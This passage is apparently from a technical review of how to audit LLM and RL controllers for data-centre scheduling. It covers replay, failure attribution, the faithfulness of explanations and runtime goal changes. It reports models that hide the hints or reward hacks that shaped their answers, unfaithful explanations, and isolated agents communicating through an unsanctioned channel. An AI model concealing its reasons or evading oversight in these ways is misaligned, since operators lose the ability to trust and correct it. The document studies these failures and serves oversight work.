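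Tools also make replay difficult, because the information they return changes. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) showed that a replay can fail even with no language model involved. Liu and Lu reran the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were in the printed output, but the experiment shows that one undocumented setting can spoil a replay.

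Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a recorder for agent teams that stores:

- the task, the starting state and the configuration
- every request to a model or tool, with the full result
- which events depended on which others, and the order in which they happened

To replay a run, the software restarts the team but returns the recorded results instead of calling the models and tools. It stops if a new request differs from the recorded one. The investigator can choose a point where the software switches back to live models and tools, then change one thing and see what follows. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that designers need a rule for requests that have no recorded answer, which are likely once an agent starts to behave differently.

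Recording adds very little delay. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that took 23 microseconds per event. Its full replays were identical 20 times out of 20 and didn't call a model. Chawla and Koul tested it on only six failures, with simulated model calls.

Luan and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 536 failures by three kinds of agent team on web tasks. When they ran a task again at temperature zero, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Replaying the record up to the faulty step and continuing live raised this to 81%. The improvement was limited partly because most faults came early, which left only two or three recorded steps to reuse. With at least nine steps to reuse, replay reproduced the failure more often than a fresh run did, by 26 percentage points.

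They also took 54 tasks that a team had originally completed and reran each one three times. More than half of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. If an engineer changes a prompt after an incident and the next run succeeds, that success is therefore weak evidence that the change fixed the fault. One team failed to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, then gave the accepted answer on a second run, still without finding the weather records. It said it was relying on general historical patterns.

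### Naming the agent at fault

An investigator with a complete record and a working replay still has to find the fault. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, names 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists these groups as faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in verification. In DCcluster-Opt, a validator with no rule about deadlines would be a design fault, and a planner that ignored the analyst's strategy would be misalignment. If no agent compared the sensor agent's text with the raw numbers, that would be a gap in verification.

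Luan and colleagues condensed the taxonomy into four patterns and sorted their 536 failures by the main pattern in each. In 38%, an agent carried on despite an unresolved error or missing result. In 26%, the plan, the action and the outcome didn't match. Agents broke a stated constraint in 23% and repeated themselves without making progress in 13%. Proportions from web tasks may not hold for a power grid, but the categories are useful because different failures need different repairs. An agent that carries on after a failed reading needs a rule that makes it stop, and a more capable model might not help.

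Classifying a failure is easier than locating it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this from the log alone. They collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams, all but one of which an algorithm had generated, and asked for the agent responsible and the decisive step. They define a decisive step by what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the same run with a correct action by agent i at step t and suitable changes afterwards. The step is decisive if

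Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The researchers tried three methods with GPT-4o: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until the model saw a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake.

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with a headline accuracy of 53.5%, and reading step by step worked best for identifying the step, with 14.2%. Both figures are averages over tests with and without access to the correct answer to the task. An operator investigating an incident may not know what the right decision would have been, so the table gives the results without that answer. The last row is from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which mapped how each step influenced later ones and used Claude Opus 5.

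| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step in the generated teams' logs. By August 2026, the best method found it more than half the time, but those logs have at most ten steps. The hand-built team's logs have as many as 130 steps, and the best methods still missed the decisive step in seven cases out of ten. Another method identified the right agent in these logs 72% of the time.

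If each of the six agents in DCcluster-Opt writes one message per 15-minute cycle and someone notices a late job after four hours, the investigator has 96 messages to search. In logs of about that length, the 2025 methods almost never found the decisive step. A scheduler's log is in some ways easier to search than the logs from these web tasks, because the agents always act in the same order and ordinary software can check many of the figures.

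People also find tracing faults hard. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first judgements. In Luan and colleagues' study, three annotators all chose the same step in 74% of cases. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be defensible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also warns that scores depend on where the labelled mistakes tend to fall in the log, so a method might score well by favouring those positions.

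A newer test set, Who&When Pro, reduces doubt about the labels. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the test set's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

An approximate answer can still save time. In *DeFA* (2026), a simple step-by-step method found the exact step in 22–27% of the original 184 failures but came within three steps in about 60%, though three steps is a wide margin in a log of ten. The methods are also more reliable over many failures than over one. All three of the 2025 methods identified which agent in the hand-built team caused the most failures. An operator could use them to decide which agent to replace, but shouldn't rely on them to establish who or what caused a particular outage.

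### From a wrong digit to a sensible plan

Suppose the third site's carbon intensity has risen and the simulator reports it as 0.212. When the sensor agent rewrites the numbers as labelled text, it writes 112 g/kWh instead of 212. It lists the other two sites correctly, at 194 and 120.

The analyst reads that the third site has the cleanest electricity and recommends moving work there. The planner sends T-12 to the third site. The validator confirms that the site exists and approves the list, and the executor submits it. The written explanation cites 112 g/kWh, as the published one does. If the job uses 100 kWh, the team expects to save 8.2 kg of CO2 compared with leaving it at the first site. The move actually adds 1.8 kg, while moving the job to the second site would have saved 7.4 kg.

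Every agent after the sensor agent acted reasonably on what it received, and no alarm went off. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of failures in agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without an error signal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a similar case in a team that estimated probabilities. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied real evidence for it.

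If the log begins with the sensor agent's text, an auditor will find the reasoning sound throughout. A short program can catch the mistake at once by comparing 0.212 with 112, but it needs the raw reading to be in the log too. The analyst's written reasoning can't replace that reading, even if it gives the analyst's true reasons.

It isn't obvious which agent was at fault. The sensor agent's mistake is decisive under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, because correcting it would have changed the plan. The validator could also have stopped the plan by comparing the text with the raw reading. Choosing the earliest step puts the fault on the sensor agent, but an engineer might learn more from the missing check, since a language model will probably miscopy a digit again.

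A faulty data feed would be harder to catch, because the raw reading and the text would agree. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou distinguish a complete trace, which lets someone reconstruct the decision, from a sufficient one, which shows that the evidence justified it. This trace would be complete, but the error could be found only by checking the reading against a separate source, such as the grid company's own figures.

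### Channels outside the log

A trace can also look complete when it isn't, because a log covers only the channels it is set up to record. A technician may change a setting by hand after a phone call, or two agents may share a memory file that nobody thought to log. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

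Strict permissions help by leaving agents fewer places to write, and Nian and colleagues showed that investigators can sometimes recover part of the missing information about who was responsible. Operators can also look for gaps by comparing the controller's log with the equipment's independent records. If a site received a job that doesn't appear in the executor's log, the command came from somewhere else. This comparison would not reveal agents that exchanged information privately and then acted on it through the normal route, because every command they sent would have a matching record.

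## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A good log preserves the controller's own explanation of each decision, and an auditor has to decide how far to trust it. That depends on three questions:

- Can an operator understand the explanation?
- Are its claims about the system correct?
- Did the reasons it gives determine the action?

In DCcluster-Opt's sample explanation, the language model wrote that it was sending jobs to the third site because of that site's low carbon intensity, 112 grams per kilowatt-hour. An operator can understand this and check the figure. But the explanation would be just as clear, and the figure just as correct, if the model had sent the jobs there by default, whatever the site's carbon intensity. The explanation is faithful only if the carbon figure influenced the decision in the way the model described.

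Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it, such as a judge who reads why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. They also consider perfect faithfulness unrealistic, because an explanation simplifies the model's computation and so loses information. They suggest asking how faithful a model's explanations are, and for which kinds of decision.

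### How a distilled model can give the wrong reason

Suppose the third site usually has the cleanest electricity in the evening. The RL scheduler receives both the time and the carbon figures, so it may have learned to send jobs there at six o'clock regardless of the carbon figures. The language model that imitates it then trains on hundreds of evening examples in which jobs go to the third site. It could learn to follow the clock, to follow the carbon figures or to favour whichever site is listed last, because all three rules fit the examples.

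When an operator asks for a reason, the language model draws on its general knowledge that clean electricity is a good reason to choose a site. It may therefore cite carbon even if neither it nor the RL scheduler used the carbon figures. Nobody would notice until jobs went to the third site on an evening when its electricity was dirty.

DCcluster-Opt's sample gives the decision before the explanation. A language model writes one word at a time, so an explanation written after a decision can't have influenced it. If the model wrote its reasons first, they could affect the decision, but they still might not.

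Guillen-Perez and colleagues count it as an advantage that their controller can "justify any decision with data". For an auditor this is a weakness, because the controller could then produce a justification for a bad decision too.

A fine-tuned model may still be able to describe some of its own habits accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between two items of the same kind, such as flats or refrigerators, by weighing five features. The weights were random, and the models never saw them. After the models had learned to choose as these people would, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each feature and compared their answers with the weights implied by the models' own choices.

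The correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, they were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't account for the result. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 when tested on people whose weights weren't part of that training.

This is the closest evidence on whether a distilled scheduler could report its own reasons, since such a scheduler also learns from choices without explanations. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. The further training also relied on a list of the correct weights, and nobody has such a list for an RL network.

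### The expert's comments in LC-Opt

Naug and colleagues asked people who knew the field to judge a language model's explanations of cooling decisions. In the published examples, the RL policy chose the settings and the language model explained them afterwards. The judges considered whether each explanation agreed with the readings and the action, covered every relevant part of the action, and was factually correct and consistent with theory. Naug and colleagues call the first criterion "faithfulness", but an explanation can meet it without giving the real reason for the action.

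The paper includes only two rated examples, each with one comment from an expert. It reports no scores and no test of whether the stated reasons caused the actions. The readings for the two examples are below, with temperatures converted to Celsius.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First example:** temperature | 42.3°C | 40.9°C | 38.1°C |
| Heat from servers | 46.8 kW | 46.8 kW | 31.6 kW |
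| Share of coolant | 24% | 35% | 41% |
| **Second example:** temperature | 34.1°C | 33.6°C | 36.6°C |
| Heat from servers | 21.6 kW | 44.8 kW | 33.7 kW |
| Share of coolant | 19% | 61% | 20% |

In the first example, the language model wrote that temperatures were "within tolerable bounds", so the controller had raised the coolant's target temperature to 40.95°C to save energy. It added that branch 3 received the most coolant, "targeting demand". The expert agreed that moderate temperatures explained the higher target, but objected that the explanation didn't fully account for the other values and included no reason for dividing the coolant that way.

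The readings point to a more serious problem. Two of the three branches were already above 40°C, the upper limit that Naug and colleagues use to score their controllers, and coolant at 40.95°C couldn't cool them below that limit. Branch 3 got the most coolant although it was the coolest and produced the least heat. The explanation makes a questionable action sound sensible, and the expert's comment doesn't mention the conflict with the readings.

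The expert called the second example "one of the better examples" because it covered all three branches. In it, the language model wrote that branch 2 was relatively cool, so the controller could redirect cooling to hotter or busier branches. But branch 2 received 61% of the coolant, and a better explanation would have been that it produced the most heat. The model also recommended moving some coolant from branch 1 to branch 3, which fits the heat figures. An operator could have benefited from this advice while learning the wrong reason for the original action.

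An appendix contains seven more explanations. In three of them, the model wrote that one branch was getting slightly more coolant, when another had the largest share. One of these also gave the flow as 28.11 kg/s, when the controller had set 27.87. The differences are small, but a short program could catch all of them by comparing the text with the action.

A larger panel of experts could find more factual errors but couldn't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they wouldn't need the explanation if they already knew how the model had reached its decision.

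### Checking the carbon claim

DCcluster-Opt's sample explanation gives carbon figures that support the choice of the third site, but it leaves out the emissions from moving the jobs. An auditor can work out when this omission matters.

Take a job at the second site, where the grid emits 120 g/kWh. Let E be the energy the job uses, and assume for now that it would use the same amount at either site. Let T be the energy needed to transmit its data. The simulator charges transmission at the carbon intensity of the site the job leaves, so:

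- Running the job at the third site saves E × (120 − 112) = 8E grams.
- Transmitting its data adds 120T grams.

The move raises emissions if 120T is greater than 8E, or

T/E > 8/120 ≈ 6.7%

Moving the job increases carbon emissions if transmission uses more than about 6.7% of the job's own energy. For a job from the first site, at 194 g/kWh, the threshold is 82/194, or about 42%.

At the simulator's 0.06 kWh per gigabyte, moving a job that uses 100 kWh and has 200 GB of data takes 12 kWh for transmission, or 12% of the job's own energy. Moving it from the second site would save 800 g at the data centre but add 1,440 g on the network, a net increase of 640 g.

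The assumption of equal energy use also matters, because a data centre in a cooler place may need less power for cooling. The threshold would rise from 6.7% to about 11% if the job used 5% less energy at the third site, and fall to 2% if it used 5% more. The explanation gives outdoor temperatures for the first and third sites but not for the second, so an operator can't tell which way to adjust the figure.

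The explanation may be faithful even though it leaves out transmission. The controller's default inputs don't include data size, so the decision may not have taken it into account. In that case the auditor should ask for a change to the controller's inputs, because a fuller explanation of the same decision would only hide the missing input.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentions the hint.

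Researchers at Anthropic used this method with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In a related experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to use hints to earn rewards, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

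Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged across models from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
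| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The lowest figure is relevant to the agent team in DCcluster-Opt. Its analyst receives a summary of the previous cycle, so it could keep following an earlier strategy without giving that as a reason.

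Young's rates are higher than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were broader, and the model may have changed between the tests. The rate also depended on the method of judging. On the same 10,276 cases, a combination of keyword search and three language models found acknowledgements in 82.6%, 13 percentage points more than the single judge used for Young's main results.

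Operators may see even less than these figures suggest, because many models write a long private working text before a short answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint only in its working text, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint nowhere. An operator should therefore save the working text as well as the displayed explanation, though that text sometimes omits an important influence too.

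These tests use misleading hints, which a scheduler wouldn't normally receive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used ordinary cases and got more encouraging results. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, along with a short description of the patient. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer for a similar patient, with and without the first model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

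(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score would be 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%.

A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about its decisions that other models lack. It also counts against the arrangement in LC-Opt's examples, where a separate language model explains an RL policy's actions.

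However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five of the models that Mayne and colleagues used as predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness can lead to different conclusions, and treats their validity as an open problem. A good score on medical questions therefore can't certify a scheduler, and the operator has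 to test the scheduler on its own decisions.

### Tests an operator could run

An operator can test an explanation by changing the input it cites and seeing whether the action changes. In DCcluster-Opt, the operator could do this by running a copy of the controller and making a few edits to the text it receives.

The operator should first run the unaltered case perhaps 20 times, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If the jobs go to the third site in 19 of the 20 runs, and in 18 of 20 after the carbon figures change, carbon probably had little influence. The sample decision suggests several changes:

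| Change | Expected result if carbon decided | What another result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the carbon figures of the first and third sites | Jobs go to the first site | Carbon mattered little, or the third site's other advantages outweighed it |
| Change the time from 18:00 to 03:00 and nothing else | Jobs still go to the third site | The controller follows the clock |
| List the sites in a different order | Jobs still go to the third site | The controller favours a position in the list |
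| Stop asking for an explanation | Jobs still go to the third site | Asking for reasons changes the decision |

The operator could also ask the model what would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this approach, on the principle that making the change a model names should alter its decision. Suppose the model's answer is that it would have chosen the second site if the third site's carbon intensity had been above 120. The operator can try 121, 130 and 150. If the jobs still go to the third site each time, the model has misdescribed its rule.

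Changing one input at a time can miss a real reason. The sample explanation cites the third site's cool weather, free processors and clean electricity. If any one of these would have been enough to send the jobs there, changing only the carbon figure won't move them, even though clean electricity was a real reason. The operator should therefore also change the reasons in combination. Three reasons, each left alone or reversed, give eight versions of the case.

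*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections to such tests. Language models can react to trivial edits, such as the removal of a comma, so a changed decision doesn't always mean that the new figure mattered. Repeating each test with slightly different wording helps with this problem. Unnatural inputs can also produce unusual behaviour, so the operator can take altered readings from the site's own history, much as Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real datasets.

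One test says little about a controller's explanations in general, so the operator should run many and count the results. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, record whether each change to the input altered the decision and whether the explanation mentioned the change. They then calculate the correlation between the two. Suppose an operator runs 100 tests with these results:

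| | Explanation mentioned the change | Explanation didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 40 | 10 |
| Decision stayed the same | 10 | 40 |

The correlation is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50), or 0.6. Listing every input in every explanation would not raise a model's correlation, because the model would also mention the changes that made no difference.

Cheah and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two models that Naug and colleagues also used to explain cooling decisions. Both initially scored close to zero, meaning that whether they mentioned a change was almost unrelated to whether it mattered. Reinforcement learning that rewarded faithful explanations raised the score to as much as 0.66. But models that learned to disclose the influence of inserted words mostly failed to disclose the influence of a user's stated opinion, and vice versa. A scheduler trained to disclose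 the influence of carbon might therefore still fail to disclose the influence of price.

### Auditing without the reasons

An auditor may not need the model's reasons. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou argue that auditability depends on the record and "is not a narrative property". A good record lets an auditor judge whether the evidence supported a decision, whatever caused the controller to make it. If the record includes the 200 GB of data that moved with the job from the second site, the auditor can calculate that the move added 640 g of CO2, however persuasively the model wrote about clean electricity.

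This is a strong reply for decisions that have already happened, and it also suggests a safer use for the explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating them as arguments for people to evaluate, without assuming that they describe the model's reasoning. An operator can check the claim that the third site is cleaner and ask about transmission without knowing whether either influenced the controller. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that explanations are not enough for high-stakes autonomous systems without monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

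The record is less help in predicting what the controller will do next. Suppose the scheduler sends jobs to the third site every evening for a month, and that site has the cleanest electricity every time. The log will contain thirty sound decisions with good outcomes, and they will look the same whether the scheduler chose the site by its carbon figures or by the time of day. A longer record may include evenings when another site is cleaner, but by then the scheduler may have sent some jobs to the wrong site. An operator can find out beforehand by changing the inputs to a copy of the controller.

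The real reason also matters for repairs. If jobs keep going to a site with dirty electricity and the model's explanations cite carbon, an engineer might spend days checking the carbon data. If the scheduler is actually choosing sites by time of day, correcting that data won't change where the jobs go.

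## Changing the controller's goals while it runs

Suppose a heatwave strains California's power grid. At 17:30, the grid company asks a data centre there to stay below 20 MW from 18:00 to 20:00. The data centre is drawing 24 MW, and its controller normally sends computing work to whichever site has the cleanest electricity. The operator has half an hour to make the controller put the grid emergency ahead of reducing carbon emissions, and could try four ways of doing so.

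| Method | When the change takes effect | What needs retesting | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain an RL policy | After about 12 hours, for DCcluster-Opt's scheduler | The whole new policy | A machine-learning engineer |
| Change a weight or limit in a conventional optimiser | The next time it calculates a plan | Whether a workable plan still exists, and what it gives up | A control engineer, or an operator with a suitable screen |
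| Generate a new policy | Almost at once for a change that engineers prepared for, otherwise after 37 to 96 minutes | The generated policy | An operator for prepared changes, engineers for others |
| Rewrite a language model's instructions | At the next decision, up to 15 minutes away in DCcluster-Opt | Whether the model obeys, and what else changed | Anyone with permission to edit the prompt |

Retraining would finish at about 05:30 the next morning. An engineer would also have to code a new penalty for the reward, because none of DCcluster-Opt's built-in penalties covers the power drawn by a single site. The scheduler's 34 inputs don't include an emergency warning either. Feeding the existing scheduler a false, very high carbon figure for California would be quicker and would probably make it send new jobs elsewhere, but the log would then contain a false reading.

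A conventional optimiser predicts the results of possible plans and picks the one that scores best on its objective while staying within its limits. Model predictive control (MPC) repeats this calculation at every step. An engineer can add a new limit, such as keeping power at or below 20 MW from 18:00 to 20:00, and the next plan will meet it if the predictions are accurate. Increasing the weight of the penalty for exceeding 20 MW is less reliable, because the optimiser may still exceed it if every alternative scores worse. However, a strict limit may leave no permissible plan.

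Operators can sometimes adapt a controller without editing the optimiser themselves. In *ChatMPC* (2023), a user comments on the controller's behaviour in ordinary language, and an interpreter adjusts the controller's parameters. In the example of an electric wheelchair, the controller acts every few milliseconds, and the comments take effect over seconds or minutes. *InstructMPC* (2025) uses a language model to turn instructions into predictions for the optimiser. In both designs, the optimiser still chooses the actions.

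### Preparing policies in advance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, avoid retraining during operation by doing most of the work beforehand. Their system controls data-centre cooling and adapts to two kinds of change: the number of installed servers, and the temperature or humidity limits promised to customers. The preparation has four steps:

1. An operator states an objective, such as using as little cooling power as possible while keeping a hall within its temperature limits. A language model writes several reward functions in code and leaves the limits as adjustable values.
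2. The software trains policies with each reward function at the extremes of the range, such as the most servers with the lowest temperature limit. The language model receives the results and writes better versions.
3. The software trains a policy for each of many combinations of servers and limits, using the best reward function, and records what each policy does.
4. It uses these records to train a hypernetwork, which is a neural network that produces the weights of another network.

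The hypernetwork is a function θ = H(μ, ψ) that takes a description of the servers, μ, and the limits, ψ, and outputs the weights, θ, of a complete policy. When a customer's temperature limit changes, the operator enters the new value and the hypernetwork produces a new policy without further training.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this over 40 simulated days, with new limits on day 14 and more servers on day 28. An ordinary RL policy needed ten days to retrain, during which the temperature was outside the limits by a daily average of up to 4°C. With DCoPilot, that average stayed below 0.1°C. However, the ordinary policy had to learn while running the plant. Preparing DCoPilot included training policies for eight combinations, which took about eight minutes of simulation, so an operator with a good simulator could probably retrain an ordinary policy in much less than ten days.

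The researchers also compared four methods on five cooling tasks. The table shows how far the temperature strayed outside its limits on average.

| Method | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|
| A language model writes conventional control code | 0.05–0.36°C |
| A language model chooses each action | 3.13–5.90°C |
| A language model designs the reward for one RL policy | 0.99–8.78°C |
| DCoPilot | 0.01–0.19°C |

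The paper's text gives 0.77°C as the best result among the other methods, but its table shows that conventional control code did much better. In a further test with changed limits and numbers of servers, this code had the same average temperature errors as DCoPilot, 0.43°C and 0.38°C. DCoPilot was more efficient, but by varying amounts. In one task, the site's total energy use was 1.63 times that of its computers with DCoPilot and 1.75 times with the conventional code. In another, the figures were 1.68 and 1.69. An operator who mainly wants to change temperature limits might therefore prefer the conventional code, because an engineer can read it.

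GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model that chose each action, handled new temperature limits well, with an average error of 0.33°C, but it broke them whenever the site had 140 or more servers. The result may not apply to current models.

In the California emergency, DCoPilot could help immediately if its operator raised the permitted temperature from 22 to 27°C, which would normally reduce the power needed for cooling. A cap on total power is a different kind of objective. The researchers mention it as a possible use, but it isn't among their five tasks, so engineers would have to repeat the preparation. That took 37 minutes for eight combinations and 96 minutes for 32 on a machine with four graphics chips, so even the shorter run would finish at 18:07. The method also doesn't cover changes to the layout of the cooling system, and it has no separate check to stop a generated policy from breaking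 a limit.

### Does the model obey a new prompt?

Rewriting a prompt is the quickest way for an operator without programming skills to change the controller's goals. Guillen-Perez and colleagues argue that operators can change objectives and constraints "on-the-fly" by doing this, which would let the controller "react instantly to unforeseen events". But their published experiments with the language model vary the number of data centres, not the instructions, so they provide no evidence for this claim.

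Their distilled model may not follow a new goal, because it learned from the decisions of an RL scheduler with one fixed set of priorities. If its training prompts mentioned a goal, the goal never changed, so the model could have learned to ignore it. A general-purpose model might follow a new instruction more readily, but it would lack the scheduling skill that distillation provides. A simple test is to give the distilled model the same hundred states with the old instruction and then the new one, and count the jobs it sends to California each time.

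*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Five language models controlled a heater and a fan to make the air temperature in a box about half a metre wide follow a changing target. Each made a decision every minute for about six hours. In some runs, the researchers changed only the prompt, telling the model that its first priority was to use the heater as little as possible and its second was to match the target.

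Qwen-3, with 14 billion parameters, used less heat, and its average error rose only slightly, from 0.086°C under the original prompt to 0.098°C. GPT-4o also used less heat and kept its error below 0.2°C. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model that had performed adequately under the original prompt, almost stopped heating, and its error rose to 6.5°C. The two smallest models used the heater more than before. When the researchers asked the models to use the fan less instead, GPT-4o did so but controlled the temperature much less accurately.

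Østensen and colleagues treat Mistral's result as a failure to balance two goals, and it did try to use the fan to raise the temperature. But a literal reader could defend its decision to stop heating, because the prompt put low heater use first and set no limit on the temperature error. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o did what the researchers presumably wanted, though the prompt didn't quite specify it. An operator who tells a scheduler to put the grid first and carbon second likewise leaves unspecified how much carbon it may emit to serve the grid.

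This is encouraging evidence that a capable model can follow a changed priority, and the newest models would probably do better than the ones tested. However, each run had one goal from start to finish, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the goal changes partway through, when the model may still have earlier messages about the old goal.

Research on control rooms offers a better way to measure compliance. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* describes 118 test tasks and several rules that must hold in every run, such as a maximum number of steps. The test software reconstructs each action from the audit trail instead of relying on the model's account of it. These rules stay fixed, but an operator could use the same method to check whether a scheduler kept within a new power limit.

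### When an audit goes out of date

Suppose an auditor spends a week testing the scheduler with version 14 of its prompt and finds that 1% of tasks finish late. The operator then replaces the prompt with version 15. The auditor's figure may no longer be right, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Changing the prompt without testing it first lets the operator respond faster in an emergency, but the lack of testing also makes the change risky.

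Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains the difficulty by distinguishing between carrying out a policy and generating one. If a controller carries out a fixed policy, its response to every situation is set before it starts running, so engineers can test the policy itself. If it generates a policy from a goal while running, that policy doesn't exist until someone sets the goal, so engineers have to test the process that generates it, which could produce many different policies. Foster treats this as a matter of degree, from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended agents.

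DCoPilot falls somewhere in the middle. Its hypernetwork generates policies, but within a range that engineers know in advance. One test covered temperature limits from 22 to 27°C and between 100 and 150 servers, which makes 6 × 51 = 306 combinations in whole numbers. Running a policy in the researchers' simulator took between about 50 seconds and two minutes, so an auditor could try all 306 in roughly four to ten hours. The instructions that an operator might write in English are too varied to test exhaustively.

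Like the designers of runtime assurance, Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits in a separate program that is small enough to check thoroughly. In the California example, this program would reject any plan that took the site above 20 MW, regardless of the prompt. Someone would still have to enter the new limit in a hurry, but a colleague could check a number and its start and end times much more easily than the effect of a new paragraph on a language model.

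### Five levels of agency

A new goal can come from the controller itself as well as from its operators. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) sorts controllers into levels by what they can change about themselves while running. Each level includes the powers of those below it.

| Level | What the controller can change | Data-centre example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A scheduler with fixed weights |
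| 2 | Its parameters and memory | A scheduler that keeps learning from late jobs |
| 3 | Which prepared method or tool it uses | Switching between a carbon-saving and a power-saving scheduler |
| 4 | How its components connect | Adding a forecasting step before the planner |
| 5 | Its objective | Deciding that the grid now matters more than carbon |

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, the ability to run without help. The RL scheduler in DCcluster-Opt can run unattended for a month and still be at level 1. A controller also doesn't move up a level when an operator edits its prompt, because the change comes from outside the controller.

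The proposed agent team's level is harder to determine. Its analyst receives feedback from the last cycle and writes a strategy, and the published sample begins by stating "the global objective". The team is below level 5 if the analyst only repeats a goal that the operator set. If the analyst can change the goal in response to feedback, the team has reached level 5, perhaps without anyone having decided to give it that power.

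### Why switching and delay can make a system unstable

A control system is stable if disturbances, such as a sudden rise in temperature, die away. Eslami and Yu show that a controller can become unstable by switching between two settings that are each stable on their own.

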